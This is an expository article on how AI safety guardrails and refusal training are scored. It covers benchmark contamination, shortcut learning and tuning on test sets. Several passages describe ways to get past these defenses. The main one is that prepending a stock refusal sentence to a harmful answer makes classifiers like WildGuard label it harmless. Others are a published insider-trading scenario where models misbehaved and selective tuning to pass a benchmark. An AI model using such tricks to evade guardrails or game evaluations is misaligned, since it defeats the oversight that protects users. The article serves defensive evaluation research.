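# Safety Defenses Tuned to the Benchmark Their Designers Had in View

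## How safety defenses are built and scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help with most requests, including ones their developers would rather they refused, such as planning a fraud or writing abuse aimed at a real person. Two defenses are common. A *guardrail model* is a separate classifier that labels a user's request, or the model's answer, as allowed or not. *Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. If a product uses both, a harmful request has to get past the guardrail and the model before it does any damage.

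Developers mostly judge these defenses by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with known labels. The benchmark often covers the same list of harms as the defense, and sometimes it comes from the same data. A defense can then score very well and still miss threats worded, categorized or delivered differently.

### From a list of harms to a score

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way of building a guardrail model in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*: define a taxonomy of risk categories, collect examples for each, and fine-tune (further train) an existing model as a classifier. Someone then has to choose a threshold and report a score.

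Meta's Llama Guard is an early example (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The researchers began with a harm policy, the written list of forbidden categories that a defense enforces. They point out that the policy also needs guidelines on what is and isn't allowed within each category. Their policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. They took opening prompts from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, had one of Meta's own models write replies, and had an in-house red team (people whose job is to make systems fail) label the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses. They randomly assigned three quarters of these to training and one quarter to evaluation. The finished guardrail, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, reads a conversation together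 with the policy and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories violated. The probability behind that verdict serves as the guardrail's score.

Google's ShieldGemma followed in 2024, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It answers yes or no to whether a text breaks a stated rule. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, relied mainly on synthetic examples. A language model generated 100,000 examples and another 20,000 meant to be harder or more varied, and the team added 14,000 from Anthropic. An algorithm picked 15,000 from this pool, favoring examples on which an existing model was unsure and skipping near duplicates. Three raters labeled each one. The team used 10,500 for training, to match the size of Llama Guard's training set, and 4,500 for testing.

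WildGuard shows the common origin of training and test data most plainly, because its developers published both. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) built it at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals at once. Their harm policy has 13 subcategories under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. For each subcategory, the researchers listed specific topics, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the topic and definition, and collected the requests it wrote. They also had it write harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Another program disguised many of the requests, following methods real users had tried.

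The resulting dataset, WildGuardMix, has a training part of 86,759 items, about 87 percent of them synthetic and only 2 percent from real conversations. The test part, WildGuardTest, began as 1,725 pairs of prompt and response split off from the same synthetic material. Three people labeled each test pair, whereas GPT-4 supplied or checked most of the training labels. But the test requests come from the same generator as the training requests, and use the same topics and set of disguises. The researchers filtered the harmful prompts for near copies, but the filter compares short runs of words and can miss a paraphrase.

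Testing on a random split is legitimate, since it shows whether a classifier has learned anything beyond its own examples, but it is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle requests from other sources. Zeng and colleagues concede that the comparison with GPT-4 on their own test set favors ShieldGemma, because ShieldGemma was trained on similar data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) still follows this practice. It presents three versions of a new guardrail, each trained on one dataset, and draws its test sets from the same three datasets, including WildGuardMix. Training sets have meanwhile grown much larger. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, according to *TRACE* (2026), was trained on 1.19 million labeled prompts and responses, about 85 times Llama Guard's total.

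Refusal training follows much the same steps. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. Every training request has a safety category, and every category has a specification of which answers are safe. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model reads the request and the specification, reasons about whether to comply, and answers. The model being trained then learns to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for complying or refusing correctly.

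With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began to reward the safety of the answer instead of the decision to refuse. One grader gives the answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives a helpfulness score *h*, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A perfectly helpful answer that plainly breaks the policy earns 1 × 0 = 0, while a cautious overview might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Other researchers have moved in a similar direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal training as traditionally the most common approach, but reports a growing line of work that goes beyond bare refusals to offer explanations and safer alternatives. In both cases the developer uses its own policy to train the model and then to grade it. Yuan and colleagues drew their roughly 9,000 test prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, so the training and test prompts don't share a generator, but they graded the answers against OpenAI's content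 policy.

### What the scores count

Suppose a guardrail gives every request one of three scores, and a tester tries it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Guardrail's score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flags everything in the top two rows. *Recall*, the share of harmful items it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks, is 10 percent. *Precision*, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or 0.84.

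Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers recall to 60 percent, the false positive rate to 2 percent, and F1 to 0.74, although the classifier is the same. *AUC* does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Across the 10,000 such pairs in the table, the AUC is 0.87. Inan and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues report a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which also covers all thresholds. A deployer still has to choose one threshold, though, and a good AUC does not show which to use. Zeng and colleagues advise users to adjust the threshold to their own case.

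Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* that recall should come first, because missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. That may be right for some products, but recall alone is trivial to maximize. A guardrail that flags all 200 requests has a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.67, which looks passable. Precision and F1 also depend on the table's even split between harmful and harmless requests. In real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer, the same guardrail would have much lower precision.

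The choice of test items also affects scores. Some benchmarks contain only harmful requests. Liu and colleagues note that precision on these benchmarks is always 1, so F1 depends only on recall. Such a test cannot distinguish an accurate guardrail from one that blocks everything. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, all 35,938 harmless items come from one of its four source datasets, a limitation they acknowledge, so its false positive rates describe only one kind of harmless text. Scores also depend on how testers interpret labels. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and whether the tester counts it as safe or unsafe changes both recall and precision.

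Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make a defense fail. Its standard metric, for a model or a whole system, is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, 2026). In the example, 20 of the 100 harmful requests get past the guardrail at the 0.5 threshold. If the model behind it refuses 12 and answers 8, the attack success rate is 8 percent. Turning away harmless requests is called *over-refusal*. If the model also declines 3 of the 90 harmless requests that reach it, the whole system turns away 13 in 100, including the 10 that the guardrail blocked.

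Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is a share of goals achieved rather than of attacks, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1 percent, 392 tries (the number in one study they examined) raise the success rate to 98 percent. The measured rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful. If the true rate is 8 percent and the judge recognizes 90 percent of harmful answers but mislabels 5 percent of the others as harmful, the expected measured rate is 0.90 × 8 + 0.05 × 92, or 11.8 percent.

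### Five distances between training and test

Suppose a guardrail is trained partly on synthetic requests for help with fraud. The test closest to its training data uses other fraud requests from the same dataset, written by the same generator and randomly assigned to the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of text, labeled by the same rule.

A new dataset differs more from the training data. Its fraud requests might come from real users, who ramble, misspell words and paste in half a document. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, treats this as a change in the inputs but not in the correct label for any given input. In practice, two teams seldom agree exactly on which requests are harmful. A dataset with a new name may also overlap with the training data. Rao and colleagues count AegisSafetyTest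 among the public benchmarks for WildGuard, but their training set contains the prompts of its companion, AegisSafetyTrain. Prompts from Anthropic were used to train Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and also to build tests such as AegisSafetyTest and BeaverTails.

A new harm policy can change a request's label from allowed to forbidden even though the request's wording stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of financial firms, which have to enforce rules on market manipulation and confidential disclosure that general-purpose policies were not written to cover. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma read the policy as part of their input, so a user can substitute a different one without retraining. But they may not follow the new policy, since guardrails are typically trained on a fixed set of categories, as *SafePyramid* (2026) observes.

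New wording changes how a request expresses a harmful aim, while the aim and the policy stay the same. For example, the same fraud request might be written in another language or placed inside a piece of fiction. This is also a shift in inputs, but a controlled one, because each reworded item is paired with its original. If the guardrail flags the original but passes the new version, and the aim really is the same, the wording must have caused the difference.

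An adaptive attacker sees what the defense blocks and changes the attack in response, so the test items depend on the defense and no fixed set can replace them. A score against such an attacker means little unless testers state the terms of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify a threat model that covers what counts as success, which goals the attacker has, and what resources and information the attacker can use.

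Testing a guardrail on another team's benchmark usually changes the dataset, the wording and, to some extent, the policy all at once.

### Five reasons for a gap

The *generalization gap* is a defense's score on familiar test data minus its score on a kind of data the developers did not use to build it. If a guardrail's recall is 80 percent on its own test set and 60 percent on another, the gap is 20 points. Both scores must use the same metric and threshold, and for precision or F1, both test sets must have the same share of harmful items. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, uses the term more narrowly, for the part of a drop that comes from chance in drawing the test items. Chance needs to be ruled out because, with 100 harmful items in each test, it could produce a gap of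 about ten points, though probably not twenty.

The drop from 80 to 60 percent could also come from *contamination*, meaning that test items or near copies of them appear in the training data. Suppose 50 of the 100 familiar harmful items have a near copy there, and the guardrail catches all 50 of those and 30 of the other 50. Its recall on the full set is 80 percent, but its recall on the items it has not seen is only 60 percent.

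*Shortcuts* can produce the same figures. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. A guardrail's shortcut would rely on a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make a text harmful, such as a phrase that the generator favored in harmful requests. If 50 of the familiar items contain the phrase and none of the new ones do, recall can again be 80 and 60. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* notes that such features can end up in a dataset even when its makers try to keep them out.

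*Selection on the test* can also inflate scores. Developers try many versions of a defense and keep the one that does best on the test set, so its score is partly luck. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated, adaptive use of held-out data easily leads to overfitting to that data. If twenty versions all had a true recall of 60 percent and made their errors independently, the best-scoring one would typically reach about 69 percent on 100 items, so selection could account for roughly half of the example gap. Mild forms are common. Rao and colleagues compared six base models on WildGuardTest and the public benchmarks before choosing one, although they report that the margins were small. Zeng and colleagues chose among training checkpoints on separate validation data, which is safer, but they also report an "optimal F1". This is presumably the F1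 at whichever threshold makes it highest, so a deployer who must fix the threshold beforehand should expect a somewhat lower score.

If the new test uses *a different definition of harm*, the guardrail may score low even where it follows its own policy. For example, its policy might permit 25 of the 100 items the test labels harmful. If it passes those 25 and catches 60 of the other 75, its recall on the test is 60 percent, but it has caught 80 percent of what its policy forbids. Such disagreements are easy to find. ShieldGemma's policy forbids plain swearing, which fits none of Llama Guard's six categories. Llama Guard's policy explicitly covers planning a theft, and ShieldGemma's does not. Rao and colleagues themselves caution that other guardrails may score lower on WildGuardTest for this reason. *UniGuard* (2026) uses a common workaround, mapping every guardrail's labels onto "safe" and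 "unsafe". This puts the outputs in the same form, but the policies still differ.

The new test may also contain *harder items*, more subtle or more borderline than the old ones. If the guardrail catches 40 of 50 items that resemble the old ones but only 20 of 50 harder ones, its total is again 60. Recht and colleagues treat difficulty as a separate explanation from overfitting to the old test.

The same pair of numbers can therefore have several explanations, more than one of which may be true, and the difference between the numbers isn't enough to separate them. Recht and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a single model's drop how much comes from tuning on the old test and how much from a change in the data, so they scored many models on both tests. If tuning caused the drop, later models should lose more, because they were the product of more tuning.

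The other causes require different evidence. To check for contamination, evaluators have to examine the training data. To test for a suspected shortcut, they can remove it from the test items and see whether the labels flip. To check for a difference in policy, they have to relabel the new items under the guardrail's own rules. If the new items are harder, unrelated defenses should also score lower on them, provided they do not share the same training data or blind spots. The cause matters when deciding what to do about the defense. Contamination means that the old score was never a fair estimate, whereas with a policy mismatch the guardrail may work as designed but enforce the wrong rules for the product.

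## Checking what the defense has already seen

Auditing the training data is a good first check on a defense because it requires no new test items and can show that a score is worthless before anyone tries to explain it. The auditor lists the training sources, searches them for copies of the test items, looks for features that occur with only one label, and asks how often the developers used the test to choose between versions. Most of this requires access to the training data, which many developers don't provide.

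### Listing the sources

Sometimes a list of training sources is enough to show that a defense has already seen a benchmark. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a small Polish-language guardrail developed at the company Billennium. They thought PL-Guard, a public Polish safety benchmark, would be an ideal test, but found 899 of its 900 items in their own training data. The team had added PL-Guard's test files to the training pool as an ordinary source, alongside several other Polish datasets. They dropped the benchmark and reported the episode as a warning. A source list that named the split as well as the dataset would have revealed the overlap before training.

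The list must also include where each dataset came from. The *WildGuard* paper lists synthetic requests, real conversations, and items that annotators had written for earlier datasets. The annotator-written items need the most tracing because earlier datasets often have their own test sets.

Tracing training data gets difficult at scale. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a Russian and English guardrail on 464,092 items with 19,551 different source tags. WildGuardMix was among the sources, so they do not treat its test split as an independent check. They had also trained on the repository that one of their own tests came from, a Russian set of prompt injections (inputs that try to override a system's instructions).

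### Searching for copies

*MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduces an open dataset for training language models, used a fairly standard method to search its data for benchmark text. It put the benchmark text in lower case, removed common words, and cut the rest into overlapping sequences of 13 words. It then discarded boilerplate and any sequence that also occurred in the benchmark's own training split, and scanned the dataset for the remaining sequences. This works well for long exam questions, but a blunt harmful request may have fewer than 13 words and so yield no sequence to search for. An auditor of safety data therefore needs shorter sequences and a separate check for exact matches.

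A search can also fail without anyone noticing. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that the first version of the developers' search tool missed one well-known reading benchmark because of a preprocessing error and mishandled another because of its format. To guard against such failures, Oblakov and colleagues planted test items in the training data as a positive control and confirmed that their search found them, including copies with a fifth of the text cut off. They then scanned for the real test items and rescored their guardrail without the ones they found.

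| Test set | Items with a copy in training | Score on all items | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.823 | F1 0.809 (strictest cut) |
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | recall 0.999 | changes by less than 0.001 |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | recall 0.806 | recall 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 0.51 | changes by about 0.017 |

Aegis 2.0 is the most instructive row because the team had tried to keep its items out of the training data. They compared candidate data with Aegis 2.0 while assembling the corpus, but for most of the data they removed only exact matches of whole messages and flagged near copies without removing them. A stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian examples on the same topics as harmful ones.

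The scores barely move when the overlapping items are removed, but this does not show that the overlap was harmless. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-scan benchmarks, calls this the dangerous outcome because people routinely misread it as evidence that the benchmark was sound. The guardrail missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections, so removing items could hardly lower its recall. The remaining items come from the same repository as the training data and may be easy for that reason. The search may also have missed some copies. It compared words within one language, so it found an overlap of only 0.07 percent for the English version of the injection set, even though that version is a translation of the same items. Oblakov and colleagues therefore decline to treat the 0.999 as an independent estimate. The brain-scan audit adds a third score, on images from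 an outside source that do not appear in the training data, which is a much better comparison.

Searching by meaning can catch some of what a word search misses. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developers of StepGuard, a guardrail for AI agents, used one to find the closest training example for every test instruction. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that at least 99.7 percent of test instructions had no training example with a similarity of 0.90 or more. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the developers acknowledge that similarity can't show whether overlap affected the score. So they also retrained the guardrail without examples whose software tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks, and found no systematic decline. Retraining takes more work than deleting test items, but it is a better way to check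 whether overlap affected the score, since both versions are evaluated on the same test.

The same search should cover the test set itself. Near copies within a test make it less informative than its item count suggests, and they are common in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. Outsiders without access to the training data can only suspect contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, names it as a possible reason for guardrails' weaker results on new prompts.

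### Features that occur with only one label

A training set with no copies of the test can still teach a shortcut. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the training data of guardrails that judge a model's answers. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful requests are refusals, and all of these refusals are labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner family of guardrails, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58 percent) are labeled "harmful".

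The imbalance arises because developers tend to collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without that training. Even if every label is correct, a guardrail may learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. It may then let through an answer that contains a refusal but still supplies the harmful material.

To test this, Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to the start of each of the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest. They left the request and the rest of the answer unchanged, so the harmful content was still there. They tried three refusal sentences and counted a failure if any of them flipped the guardrail's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal, including one about the capital of France. They then tried to repair seven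 of the nine guardrails, and the last column shows the results.

| Guardrail | Training data | Flipped by refusal sentences | Flipped by control sentences | Flipped by refusal sentences after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% | 2.85% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% | 11.70% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% | 8.51% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | not disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% | 0.35% |
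| Llama Guard 3 8B | not disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% | 0.00% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% | not attempted |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% | not attempted |

WildGuard's result is worse than it looks because the percentages are shares of all harmful answers, including those the guardrail had already missed. WildGuard initially caught only 67.38 percent of the harmful answers, so the added sentences made it miss more than half of the answers it had caught. Fewer than 30 percent of the harmful answers stayed flagged whichever of the three sentences the researchers added.

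The controls show that the effect depends on what the added text says, not just on adding a sentence. An apology alone flipped WildGuard's verdict on 7.12 percent of the answers, an apology with a complete refusal flipped it on 37.72 percent, and a fragment that expressed no refusal flipped it on none. The refusal's position made a fairly small difference. On the test set of Aegis2, a second dataset, WildGuard flipped on 54.82 percent of harmful answers with the refusal at the start and on 59.39 percent with it at the end. Using six sentences instead of three raised GuardReasoner-1B's rate from 21.71 to 28.11 percent but hardly changed WildGuard's.

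The two guardrails trained on Aegis2 data flipped on about 5 percent, close to their control rates. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain a danger, suggest an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere, so a safe answer in that dataset doesn't have to sound like a refusal. This variety probably explains part of the result, but the guardrails also differ in their underlying models and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Size seems to matter too, as the smaller model in each family was generally more vulnerable. A stronger test would train the same model twice, with and without the varied answers.

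To repair the guardrails, Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of each network that produced the error. They kept the guardrail's parameters fixed and learned an on/off switch for each attention head and each neuron (the small units that make up the network). They trained the switches on up to 300 answers on which a refusal sentence had caused a flip, and on 150 ordinary answers to protect normal behavior. They then permanently turned off the components tied to the shortcut, between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of the total. The mean flip rate across the seven guardrails fell from 16.39 to 3.44 percent. Although they used refusals only at the start of answers, the flip rates for refusals in the middle and at the end also fell, with similar drops on two other datasets.

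There are two reasons for caution about this result. The study used the same three refusal sentences to learn the switches and to score the repair, so it shows that the repair carries over to new positions and datasets but doesn't test whether it carries over to new wording. Some guardrails also became more likely to flag answers of all kinds. Llama Guard 3 1B's recall on unmodified answers rose from 64.18 to 77.30 percent while its F1 fell slightly, which implies that its precision dropped from about 70 to about 56 percent. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from a lower threshold for calling an answer harmful.

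Developers need to check other features the same way, by counting how often each one occurs under each label, then adding or removing it to see whether the verdict changes. They can also balance features from the start. Of the 84 role-play framings that Oblakov and colleagues used in part of their training data, 78 occur with both harmful and harmless content. A classifier that uses only which words a text contains, not their order, gives a rough idea of how much of the task depends on vocabulary, and Górski and colleagues trained one for comparison.

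The test set is also worth checking. Gadzi Język, the main benchmark for the Polish guardrail, has 520 adversarial prompts, 97 percent of which fall under "crime". Górski and colleagues calculated that a program that simply flags every input as crime gets an F1 of 0.910 when all categories are pooled.

### Choosing between versions on the test

Developers can also fit a defense to a test without training on it, by using the test to choose which version to keep. Suppose a team has 50 versions of a guardrail, each truly 90 percent accurate, and tries them all on the same 400 items. The standard error of each score, which is how far it typically deviates by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The best of 50 independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the winning version will score about 93.4 percent. The extra 3.4 points come from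 luck alone, and the version's score should fall back to 90 percent on new items.

This gain grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching about 4.9 points with 1,000. Test size matters more, and with 1,600 items the gain for 50 versions would fall to 1.7 points. Versions of the same guardrail also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain further. On a very small test, the gain can approach ten points, as in the earlier example with 100 items. Selection noise cannot explain gaps of tens of points, so if a guardrail falls from 90 to 50 percent on new data, the cause is almost certainly something else.

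Selection can still decide a close ranking. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the top scorer. Górski and colleagues disclose that they selected their best model on Gadzi Język, the same benchmark on which they report a small but statistically significant lead over a rival guardrail in pooled F1. On four public datasets that neither team had used for selection, each guardrail led on two. The other measure Górski and colleagues use, an average over five categories, depends even more on luck, because one category has only four positive items in the test and a single extra miss lowers its recall by 25 points.

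The best-known attempt to measure the effect comes from image recognition, where researchers had tuned their models on the same tests for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those with the highest original scores tended to lose less, the opposite of what tuning would produce. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

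Even that explanation needed correcting. To match the difficulty of the two ImageNet tests, Recht and colleagues had used the share of human labelers who agreed that an image showed the object. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this procedure introduces a bias. When only a few people judge each image, some images look clearer than they are, and these can make the new test harder than intended. After they took new measurements and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Someone who rebuilds a guardrail benchmark faces the same problem, because it takes many raters to establish that the new requests are as clear-cut as the old ones.

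The ImageNet results offer only limited reassurance about guardrails. The ImageNet models had all trained on the same data, whereas some guardrails have trained on a benchmark's companion data and others haven't, so the guardrails' ranking could easily change on a new test. Developers can also use a test for much more than choosing the best system from a fixed list. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Dwork and colleagues, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 held-out items and 10,000 random features unrelated to the labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50 percent. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the best 500 into one classifier, which scored over 63 percent on the held-out items.

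With 10,000 items the standard error is half a point, so this gain is about 26 standard errors. No realistic number of independent tries would produce it. It arises because each feature has a small chance advantage on the held-out set, and the classifier adds up 500 of them. A safety team would do something similar if it read the test items its guardrail had missed, wrote a rule or a batch of training examples for each, and then reported the score on the same test.

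Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy that never shows the analyst the held-out data. A program compares each result on the training set with the result on the held-out set. If the two are close, it only confirms the training result. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. In the simulation this prevented the false gain, but reported scores could be off by up to four points. The program also has to stop returning results once it has found too many discrepancies.

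A simpler solution is to set some items aside and use them only once. Three of the four held-out sets that Oblakov and colleagues prepared influenced their decisions during development, but they did not use the fourth until the model was final. It has only 156 requests and 156 answers, so a measured recall of 90 percent on the requests would have a margin of error of roughly five points either way. All of the requests are attacks, so they can't be used to test whether the guardrail blocks harmless ones. The team also left this set out of their final search for copies, so they don't know how much of it remains in the training data.

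### Keeping the test out of training

Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can remove any document that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. But the string protects nothing unless developers filter for it, and it is easily lost when someone quotes or translates the items elsewhere.

One reported case suggests that publishing a test can, unexpectedly, make a model do worse on it. In 2024 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario, with a canary string, that puts a model under pressure to commit insider trading. Other researchers later wrote 200 versions with the same meaning but different lengths and ran each one 100 times on every model they tested. Llama 3.3 went along with the insider trading in more than 85 percent of runs on the published text, but in only 1 percent on shorter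 versions. Qwen 3 did so in 0 percent of runs on much shorter versions and about 30 percent on slightly shorter ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run.

The researchers suspect that the published scenario was in the newer models' training data and led them into the misbehavior it describes. If so, contamination can make a model look less safe than it is, not only safer. The evidence is only suggestive, and the researchers leave the cause open. They didn't find the scenario in any training set, rewrites close to the original in length also raised the violation rates, and a much shorter version may put less pressure on the models.

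Keeping test items private is a stronger protection. The industry association MLCommons does this on a large scale with its safety benchmark, AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report in *AILuminate* that the benchmark's first full version has 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories, divided at random into two equal sets. Developers use the practice set to find problems, and MLCommons grades with the official set, which it keeps confidential. According to the paper, 10 percent of the practice set is openly available and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public. The AI security company Gray Swan also keeps some of its test items private.

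Dividing the prompts at random makes it useful to compare results on the two sets. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of the prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.18 percentage points. A model whose rate was half a percentage point lower on the practice set would deserve a closer look.

MLCommons also keeps its judge secret. The judge is a group of models that checks whether each answer breaks the rules. A developer who had a copy could use it as a guardrail, and their system could get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. MLCommons's rules for developers discourage tuning a system to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, and violations can lead to a permanent ban.

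Private items still become less useful as models improve and prompts leak. AILuminate has reserve prompts that can replace old ones, and MLCommons (2026) plans to use measurements to decide when to replace a prompt, for example when it no longer separates good systems from bad. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100, against 75 for AILuminate. MLCommons calls the framework independent, but the AILuminate paper includes what appears to be an early version of BenchRisk's questionnaire, so the high score is not too surprising. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade. Replacing prompts also makes scores harder to compare over time, since the new set may be easier or harder.

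When test items are private, outsiders can't check them for errors or bias, and the people who run the test may have an interest in the result. Employees of Google and Meta, for example, helped write AILuminate, and their companies' systems were among the first it graded. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts and answer keys private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They also point out that anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the prompts to its owner, who may log them. This matters less for guardrails with public weights, since evaluators can run them on their own machines.

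A technical solution now exists for closed models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that Google had let outside organizations test a Gemini model without either side seeing the other's material. As Trask and colleagues explain, the test ran in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Google supplied the model, MLCommons supplied private AILuminate prompts, and each could verify which software was running before sending anything. The guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. In this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the secrecy of the prompts depended heavily on the chipmakers.

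Even if AILuminate's official prompts stayed perfectly secret, a developer could still tune a defense to that kind of prompt by training on the practice set. Both sets come from the same pool, which three main suppliers wrote to the same instructions. Each prompt is a single message, and none represents an expert attacker who adapts to the system's replies. Equal scores on the two sets would therefore rule out memorized prompts, but not a defense that works only on prompts of this kind.

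## Testing on a dataset left out of training

A developer can roughly estimate how a defense handles prompts from an unfamiliar source by leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing the defense on it. This needs no new data, because a developer who has combined ten public datasets can hold out each in turn.

### How the test works

With *K* datasets, the tester trains a classifier on *K* − 1 of them and scores it on the remaining one. The tester then trains a new classifier from scratch with a different dataset left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. This produces *K* classifiers and *K* scores, and the tester can report the scores separately or combine them.

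Ordinary cross-validation also holds out each part of the data in turn, but it splits the data at random. In the five-fold version, the tester mixes all the datasets, divides the items into five groups, and tests on each group after training on the other four. If one of the datasets has 1,000 items, the training set for each test item from it includes about 800 others with the same authors, formatting and labeling rules. Leave-one-dataset-out testing excludes all 1,000 items from training when it tests on that dataset.

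Cross-validation estimates how well a way of building a classifier works on new items from familiar sources, and leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates how well it works on a new source. Neither tests the classifier that the developer ships, which would normally be trained on all *K* datasets. Training *K* times is quick for a simple classifier, at minutes per round, but it can take a lot of compute for a fine-tuned guardrail with billions of parameters, which is probably why most of the evidence comes from small classifiers.

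Developers have begun to use the method. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report using it to test their attack detector on 16 public benchmarks, as one of several checks at every evaluation release. The detector scored far below its average on one left-out benchmark, which they attribute to that benchmark's role-playing format. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses the method with 13 datasets to test a model that predicts whether a guardrail's verdict is correct.

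### The drop on left-out datasets

The most detailed study so far, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), covers 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. Together they contain about 105,000 items, 47 percent of them harmful. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds of testing.

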